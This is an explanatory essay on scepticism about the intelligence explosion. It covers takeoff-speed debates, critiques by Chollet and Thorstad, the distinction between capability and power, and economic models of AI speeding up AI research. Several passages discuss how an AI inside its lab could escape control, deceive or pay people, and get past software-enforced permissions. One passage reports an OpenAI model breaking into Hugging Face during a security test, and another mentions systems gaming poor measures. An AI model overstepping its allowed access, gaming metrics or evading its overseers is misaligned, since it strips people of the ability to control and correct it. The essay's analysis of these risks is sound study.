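# Scepticism about the singularity and godlike AI, and the case for judging AI's impact by how organisations use it

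## The claim of an intelligence explosion and what its critics deny

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines become good enough at AI research to build better machines, which build better ones in turn, until AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. AI at that level is called superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and looser standard, usually meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Many writers use "the singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion or the moment it begins.

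Several heads of AI companies and a fair number of researchers expect something like this within years. By early 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Their critics object for quite different reasons, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating those reasons as the same.

### From Good's argument to AI 2027

The statistician I. J. Good (1962) put forward an early version of the idea. He supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. They would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. From that point, science would develop explosively.

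*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. This last step is weak, because the definition implies only that the machine designs better than people do. An explosion also requires each new design to be nearly as easy to produce as the one before. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

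The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that progress would then be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas people run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those trials faster still would open a comparable gap over us. Vinge called this a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He also thought it might not happen. If nobody managed to automate design work, hardware progress would level off and leave very powerful machines that never "wake up". Without superhuman minds, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed, which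 is roughly what some of today's sceptics expect.

AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is the most detailed recent version. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026 the company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with its models than it would without them. In March 2027 a model takes over all coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. By September a successor is better at AI research than any human, and by December there is superintelligence. Outside the company, a cheap version released in July has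 already almost stopped the hiring of new programmers, and start-ups are targeting almost every white-collar profession.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculated the timing in *Takeoff Forecast*. They first estimated how long human researchers with a fixed stock of chips would need to get from each milestone to the next. They then divided that time by a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of algorithmic research without AI that equal one week with it. The multiplier is a form of uplift, the general term for how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it.

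| Milestone | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) | Progress multiplier | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | | 2,000 | April 2028 |

Ninety-five years of human work takes less than five months at 250 times the speed. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland based on surveys of researchers and, as they acknowledge, a good deal of intuition. Their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The year in the title was their most likely one, and their medians were somewhat later. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast for full coding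 automation back by a further three to five years.

### How fast is a fast takeoff?

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. People now commonly call a takeoff of several months fast. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes recalls older, more extreme scenarios in which a small team builds a system that "goes foom", meaning that it goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time.

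Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done more than anyone to spread that picture, debated it in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection produced better animals without itself changing much, and that human brains produced better tools but have changed little since the first farmers. An AI that redesigned itself would break this pattern, he argued, because it would be improving the system that makes the improvements. Hanson replied that being able to rewrite oneself is different from knowing how to do it usefully. He also doubted that history supported Yudkowsky's argument. The great accelerations he could find were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he saw little sign that changes in how people think had caused the last two.

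The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. World output now grows by a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore mean faster growth than any large country has managed for long. Christiano, though a gradualist, gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

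Christiano argued that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse AGI would have almost as large an effect, so weaker systems should transform the world before the strongest arrive. Yudkowsky answered that the step from chimpanzees to humans multiplied the number of neurons by about as much as earlier steps that had changed little, yet it led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies constantly select their AI for usefulness and would not pass up an easy improvement.

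Christiano said that before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky compared AI improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron yields 0.999 new ones and grows without limit at 1.001. He argued that a tiny change in the design can therefore produce an enormous change in the result, and that the mediocre AI might come only a month before the great one. Alexander was not persuaded. He thought AI already contributed a little to AI research by helping programmers, and that anyone who predicts a sudden jump after a long period of gradual progress needs specific evidence for it.

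Events have borne out one of Christiano's claims, that partial automation would come first and be very useful. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reported that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than four-fifths of Anthropic's code, but no AI model could build its own successor. It is still unclear what will happen when AI takes over the last human tasks. A gradual path could also be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

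### Words that carry several meanings

"God-like AI" became a common phrase in April 2023, when the investor Ian Hogarth used it in an essay for the Financial Times. According to Longreads' summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth warned of a force beyond human control or understanding. He asked companies to cooperate, accept government oversight and spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The essay was apparently the most read story on the newspaper's site for a time, according to an update to a LessWrong forum post, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). The phrase combines extreme intelligence with extreme power, which the critics want to keep separate.

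Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves and found that they use the same vocabulary for very different ambitions. In some papers, a model criticises and revises its own answers without lasting changes to the model. In others, a model trains on data or scores that it generated itself, so the gain stays in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a smaller group, AI does AI research: it proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and finds algorithms that go into other systems. Only this last activity resembles what Good had in mind, and even here a person may review every change, audit the results of an automatic check, or not be involved at all. Nearly all the surveyed papers keep a fixed outside standard of success, usually with a human auditing the outcome.

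A small case shows how much the meanings differ. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had cut the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours, and in March 2026 he handed the job to an AI agent. A week later the agent had cut it to one hour and 39 minutes. An AI had improved the training of another AI without human intervention, which is recursive self-improvement in a legitimate sense. But the chatbot was about as capable as a model from 2019, and it did not go on to design anything. In a self-sustaining acceleration, progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing.

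These arguments often use two measures of AI ability. The time horizon, popularised by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to the METR figures in AI 2027, it doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from a little under an hour in early 2025 to more than a working day by mid-2026, which is at least three doublings. METR's tasks come mostly from software, so a one-day horizon does not mean that an AI can do a day's work in every job. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score so that models that took different tests can be compared. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.

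### What AI can do in December 2026

None of the serious sceptical positions depends on AI being weak. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work as agents, alone or in large teams. In November 2026 mathematicians and AI together proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how fast computers can multiply very large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, described AI solutions to what she calls the two big open problems in optimization. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's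 GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics right. Results on ordinary professional work are more uneven. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them.

### Four separate objections

Some critics accept that AI will help with AI research but think the feedback will fade, because ideas will get harder to find or something other than ideas will run short. Their main argument relies on bottlenecks, which are steps or inputs that limit the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become. If half of a job becomes instantaneous, the other half still takes as long as before, so the whole job is at most twice as fast. If only a tenth of the job is unchanged, the whole is at most ten times as fast.

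Believers use this arithmetic too. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, since somebody still has to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Believers and critics disagree about how much of research faster coding leaves unchanged, and whether AI will eventually take over that part too. For now the scarcest input is probably computing power, which AI companies have to divide among paying customers, training and research.

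Other critics accept that a machine could be very intelligent but deny that intelligence brings unlimited power. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that an agent also needs knowledge, which it may have to get through slow experiments, and control, meaning permission and physical means to act. In his simulations, an agent that always picks the most promising hypothesis still takes about 95 times longer to finish where tests are slow, as in physical work, than where they are fast, as in software. The model nearly assumes this result, because Luuk gives every test a fixed duration that intelligence cannot shorten. It still shows that a believer in the intelligence explosion has to argue that a superintelligence would need few experiments or could do its damage through computers alone. Luuk accepts that his bottlenecks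 are weaker in purely digital domains.

A third group looks at diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, including the changes in work, skills and rules that use requires. Firms have to reorganise, regulators have to give approval, and people have to learn what the technology is good for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, expect it to transform society over decades and under human control. This objection is easy to confuse with the fizzle, but Alexander separates the two in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that a shortage of computing power holds back AI progress, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories hold back automation. A laboratory could in principle have a superintelligence while hospitals still used outdated technology.

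Some critics call talk of godlike machines a distraction because it draws effort and political will away from the harms AI does now, and perhaps flatters the companies that sell it. A critic could believe this and still give an intelligence explosion a real chance, if they also thought nothing useful could be done about it yet. Someone who thinks an explosion is impossible could also consider such talk harmless.

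People hold these views in odd combinations. Yudkowsky agrees that regulation slows the spread of technology, and has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* in August 2026 that superintelligence would probably not come this decade and that he doubted there would ever be a single magic moment. He also warned that it could be out of our control when it does come, without far better work on safety. Hanson, the original sceptic of foom, extrapolated from farming and industry to a future economy that doubles about once a month.

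## Conceptual arguments about intelligence, power and takeover

I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers added that people would then lose control. That conclusion depends on assuming that intelligence is a single quantity, that it would keep growing very fast once machines were improving it, and that more of it brings power. Critics have attacked each assumption, mostly by questioning the definitions and logic rather than by presenting new measurements.

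### Whether intelligence is one quantity

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, published an essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". According to the summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, surroundings, other people and a culture, and that most human intelligence lies outside brains, in civilisation. Chollet held that our surroundings, not our brains, currently limit our intelligence. If so, the rest of the system would soon limit an AI that improved only its own "brain".

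Chollet also offered as evidence that, of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has on its own designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). This is true, but nobody expects a lone brain to do it. An AI company has thousands of people, many computers and the published work of everyone before them, and such companies have already built machines that outdo most mathematicians at some kinds of mathematics. A company can also copy and edit a model, which people have never been able to do with a good brain. And since companies train language models on what civilisation has written down, a new model starts with much of the intelligence that Chollet says lies outside the brain.

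In March 2026 Chollet made a different argument, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning roughly how efficiently a system turns experience into skill. This ratio has a maximum, because no reasoner can get more out of the data than the data contain, so he rejects talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000, which treats intelligence as though it had no upper limit. On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, because once the ball is nearly a sphere, further work makes little visible difference. Chollet accepts that clever people are not quite at the limit and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can mostly get these by using tools. If he is right, no machine will be as far above people as people are above dogs.

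There probably is a maximum, but it is much less clear that people are close to it, and the distance presumably varies from task to task. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They argue that many other tasks involve predicting partly random events, which trained people already do about as well as anyone could. For example, they expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. That prediction is useful because it can be tested against election results. But it has little bearing on problems whose answers are fixed but hard to find, such as those in mathematics, software security or the design of training methods, and an intelligence explosion would begin with problems of that kind.

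I doubt that tools close the rest of the gap. A person with a search engine still cannot read every paper in a field in a morning, or try ten thousand approaches to a problem at once. Smith replies to Chollet that even if no machine ever reasons much better than a clever person, people can still get more reasoners by building more data centres.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that today's systems meet neither half of Vinge's definition of the singularity. The first half requires machines that improve themselves repeatedly, but training fixes a model's weights before anyone uses it. The model that had just broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI security test was unchanged afterwards. Making a better one takes another training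 run, which people start. The second half requires machines to surpass human intelligence, and Riemer and Peter deny that the two can be measured on the same scale. Human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns by acting. A model has no body and no stake in anything, and it drafts contracts better than nearly all people but fails at things any child can do. Riemer and Peter conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether people or machines are more intelligent.

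The point about weights is correct, but Good's argument does not require a machine to alter itself while it runs, only to design another machine. The loop can pass through a company, where one model writes code and generates training data for the next. Riemer and Peter acknowledge this kind of help but answer that people still start every loop. That is true, but the human share of the work has been shrinking, and a process that a person starts and machines complete would be nearly as recursive as one with no person in it.

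Their point about the ladder is a good reason to distrust the word "superintelligence" but a weaker reason to feel safe. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Smith points out that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than people and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart, yet people took over the planet. A dangerous system would need to be superior only at the few things that decide a conflict, such as hacking, persuasion and planning, and could be poor at everything else. Smith bets that AI could take control today if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI, though he admits he may be wrong. Those are large conditions, and the last two concern physical industry more than thought.

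Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect intelligence to become radically more powerful, but reject the idea that it will take the form of a single enormous mind. They argue that earlier leaps came from new ways of combining minds: primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy. If AI continues this series, the next leap will come from a society of people and AI agents that grows more like a city than a brain.

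They also cite their own experiments on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In the working of models such as DeepSeek-R1, they found something like a debate between different viewpoints, with each questioned and checked against the others. By prompting and amplifying this debate, they showed that it accounts for the models' better accuracy on hard problems. The models learned to debate in this way from rewards for right answers alone.

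The finding concerns how a model reasons, and one company could own a whole society of such models. A society of agents could also undergo an intelligence explosion, and the AI 2027 scenario includes one inside a single company. Evans and colleagues want powers that check each other. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a corporation's hiring algorithm. This would work only if the agents had different owners and aims and did not collude. Copies of one model in one data centre would share an owner and probably the same faults. The plural view is therefore better as advice about what to build than as a forecast, and Evans and colleagues themselves end by asking whether people will build the institutions.

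### Whether the growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) leaves aside the meaning of intelligence and grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach the human level. He disputes what believers in the singularity expect next, typically a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. The philosopher David Chalmers, who gave the idea its best-known philosophical defence in 2010, considered a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

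Ordinary exponential growth takes a long time to produce a thousandfold increase. At 2% a year it takes almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years takes twenty. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad notes that world population also seemed to grow hyperbolically for a while, and that a famous 1960 paper extrapolated the curve to an infinite population in 2026.

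Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The second is that each generation of machines can produce the next quickly. If a machine can always build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the series has no obvious end. But a thousandfold increase takes 73 such steps, and the first premise has to hold at every one. Chalmers supported that premise by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

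Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that the ratio holds over dozens of generations. He also objects to treating intelligence as design ability, since Turing may well have had more intelligent contemporaries who could not have designed a computer. I think Thorstad is right on both points.

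Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom defines the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort doubles and difficulty halves each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last. As evidence that difficulty might fall this way, Bostrom supposed that systems had doubled in capacity about every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. But economists estimate that keeping chips improving at their usual pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Capacity is also different from intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

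Thorstad's positive case, that growth will probably slow, is less secure than his criticism. He expects this because of bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, which economists have expressed as a formal condition. He also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. If intelligence has no natural unit, as Chollet and others argue, that is a problem for Thorstad's argument as well as Chalmers's.

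A curve can also flatten at a fairly high level. Thorstad uses a projection in which world population levels off at about 11 billion. He calls the effect relatively modest, but 11 billion is still seven times the population of 1900. Nobody knows what a sevenfold rise in AI ability would mean, or whether it would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Thorstad accepts that some arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an intelligence explosion. Joseph Carlsmith's, for example, relies on hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons rather than godlike powers. But Thorstad thinks these arguments face three further difficulties. A slower rise gives rivals and defenders time to react. It is also harder to show that a less powerful system could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably do neither. And a distant danger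 gives people less reason to act now. The last point is much weaker now that some forecasters talk about months, but the other two still need an answer.

### Workers that a company can copy

The best replies to Chollet and Thorstad require a great deal of competent labour, not a machine with an IQ of 10,000. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson says the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations in AI may number only in the "double digits". A company with AI as good as those people could run thousands or millions of copies. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* gives an earlier and bolder estimate of perhaps 100 million human-researcher equivalents working day and night, soon at ten times human speed or more. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, expects each leading laboratory's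 effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AIs that need no sleep or food.

By Thorstad's figures, an eighteenfold rise in effort kept chips improving for four decades. Going from fifty top researchers to a million would be a far larger rise, of twenty thousand times. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, whoever is working on it. Copies of one researcher would also tend to have the same ideas and would compete for the same computers. Even AI 2027 allows for this, since its many copied coders make algorithmic progress only four times faster.

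Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his mind in the autumn of 2026 about how soon he expects superintelligence. Earlier that year he would have put it most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030. He argues that AI has become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems, that AI research consists largely of such problems, and that progress in AI research makes AI better at everything else.

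The first premise is hard to dispute. Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, that in 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most prized in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of enquiry. Patel answers that AI research needs these less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model and can do without the theory. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Patel thinks it is the kind of discovery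 AI is good at, made by persistently combining ideas from neighbouring fields.

The critic Cindy Wu replied that most of the work lies in deciding what to measure, because a system that optimises a poor measure will learn to game it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, names several measures he trusts, including how well a model predicts text that its makers held back from training and how fast it masters a video game it has never seen. He also helped fund a study comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through filtering and the use of model-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can do without experts from other fields.

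This answers part of the objection, but the analogy with mathematics is weaker when it comes to how much computation checking takes. A computer can often check a finished proof with little computation, but a training recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one. How much that matters depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large training runs.

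The step from AI research to everything else is the most speculative. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do his video editor's job. He expects AI researchers to close such gaps by making as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Learning methods do tend to spread, which supports his view. The transformer began as a tool for translation and now generates images too, and the techniques behind reasoning models started with school mathematics and simple code. But to learn a job, a model still needs examples of it or some way to practise. If models can only get good at the world's work through slow contact with it, the feedback loop has to run through ordinary firms, which would slow it down. Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that the loop is strong enough, and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times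 stronger to sustain itself.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when somebody sets it a task, from power, which is the ability to change the world. Power also requires tools, resources and permission, which people and organisations supply and can withhold. A system far more capable than any person could therefore still have little power.

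Skill at a task does not by itself give an AI power. A chess program that beats every grandmaster cannot stop anyone from switching it off, and an AI that finds every error in a company's accounts cannot move the money unless somebody connects it to the bank. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical review of their essay.

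I find the distinction sound, but although people can withhold power from AI, they may not want to. A firm that asks a person to approve each decision will be slower than a rival that does not, and once the AI is usually right, the approval becomes a formality. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes very strong forces pushing towards a handover of control, and complains that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." A forum post, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, raises a related difficulty for Narayanan, who seems to expect AI to make most of even a chief executive's decisions. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, but it is not obvious what work they will move to when machines replace their brains too.

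Permission is also a weaker safeguard when software enforces it, because a system that is very good at software may be able to get past it. This happened on a small scale in the Hugging Face break-in. Riemer and Peter blame OpenAI's security and object to describing an agent as "going rogue", which they think excuses the company's engineering. They may well be right about the blame, but the case for withholding power depends on the competence of the people who withhold it, and they were not competent enough to prevent this break-in.

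### Acting from inside the laboratory

The organisational argument is that hospitals and banks take years to adopt a technology, so society should have years to notice problems and correct them. This is plausible for AI's effects on the economy, but it leaves a gap when applied to takeover, because an AI acting from inside the company that built it would not depend on other organisations adopting it.

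An AI company gets its strongest models before anyone else and has a strong incentive to use them immediately on its own research, without waiting for outside customers to retrain their staff. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A system in that position would already have access to code, computing power and perhaps the training of its successor. It could then act outside the company by breaking into computers, making money or persuading people, and could harm people who do not use AI.

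A small group that controlled a perfectly obedient AI could also seize power, even if the AI had no ambition of its own. Doing so has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. A workforce of AI copies would remove much of that obstacle.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI has some ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Adoption statistics mostly track effects in the wider world. The point of no return could come before offices and hospitals had changed much.

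Sceptics can answer that this is a security problem, and that people know a good deal about security. A company can treat its own model as an employee it does not trust by logging what it does, keeping it off the open internet, and requiring two people to approve anything that touches the next model's training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly accepts that securing and monitoring AI systems will matter much more if they can fully build their own successors. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that people should keep control of AI development in fact as well as in name, and he supports laws to enforce this. He regards an actual surrender of control as a fairly narrow risk, and worries that fear of runaway self-improvement is leading to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect and that ban AI progress in fields such as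 biomedicine. But logging, isolation and two-person approval each slow research, and a company in a race will feel the delay every day.

Defenders such as banks, governments and rival companies can also use AI to find their own weaknesses first, and Evans and colleagues propose using public AI systems to monitor private ones. How much this helps depends on how far the laboratory's model is ahead of those outside, and therefore on the growth that Thorstad doubts. The defenders' tools will be nearly as good as the attacker's if progress is gradual, but not if a laboratory fits several years of progress into one. Slow adoption also weakens the defence, because a hospital that takes five years to adopt a new records system may take as long to adopt better protection.

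The sceptics' best remaining point is probably that AI physically depends on people. Computers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and at present people provide all of them. An AI that got rid of people before it had robots and automated factories would soon stop working. It might instead pay or deceive people into working until it no longer needed them, but that would take time and give people more chances to notice.

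Neither side has a decisive argument, because sceptics have not shown that AI companies will keep their strongest models contained and believers have not explained in detail how a contained model would go from running in a data centre to controlling the world. Opinion among those who fear a takeover has nevertheless moved quickly. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could realistically lose control of its future during 2027, though he considers it unlikely. He also reports that Christiano, who took the gradualist side against Yudkowsky, now thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

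## Economic models of AI that speeds up AI research

The faster AI can improve AI, the less time people would have to notice a dangerous AI and react to it. Economists have spent decades modelling research that builds on earlier research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply those methods to AI companies and ask what a self-sustaining acceleration, with no growth in outside inputs, would require. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, and most of the eight co-authors are academic economists. In their models, progress can slow down even after AI has taken over all of AI research, contrary to what Good expected.

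### Two loops and a threshold

The starting point is an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls. On one measure, the time it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, *A* rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Jones's equation is:

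yearly improvement in *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β stands for the difficulty of finding new ideas once people have found the easy ones.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. In this equation the exponents are the elasticities. Suppose 1−β is 0.4. If *A* rises by 1%, the next year's improvement is only 0.4% larger, so *A* grows more slowly in percentage terms. With the same staff, each doubling of *A* would cut its growth rate by about a third. Percentage growth stays constant only if this elasticity is exactly one, and it speeds up only if the elasticity is higher. Economists have found values well below one in industries from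 agriculture to semiconductors, and past data on software and AI algorithms suggest the same.

AI adds another loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% better algorithms make models 1% more capable on some scale, and 1% more capable models speed up research by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues add this to the direct effect of *A* on research. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the total is more than one.

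The table compares two invented cases on either side of the threshold. In both, the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

| | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year |
| Eleventh doubling | 2 years | 6 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | about 14 years | about 7½ years |
| Afterwards | each doubling takes longer than the last | *A* becomes infinite just before year 15 |

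Economists would say the first case fizzles, but it still brings a thousandfold gain in 14 years. Near the threshold, the two paths take a long time to separate. The infinity in the second case is a sign that the equation has stopped applying, since something would run out first. The elasticities can also change, so a company could cross the threshold and later drop back below it.

### A rough calibration

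The hardest term to measure is how much research gains from more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues work out how large that gain would have to be to sustain an acceleration. They take algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which includes staff and computing power for experiments, to be tripling every year. Tripling the effective computing power behind a model adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To sustain an acceleration, those seven points would have to help research as much as another tripling of effort would. On the calculation's logarithmic scale, this comes to about 15% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

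The estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nobody had convincingly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated their own uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or three-fifths of the gain required for an acceleration.

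The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, which would make the 9% too high as well. But the 9% is also an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising. If the gain had risen steadily from zero to 18%, the average would still be 9%, and the newest models would already be over the threshold.

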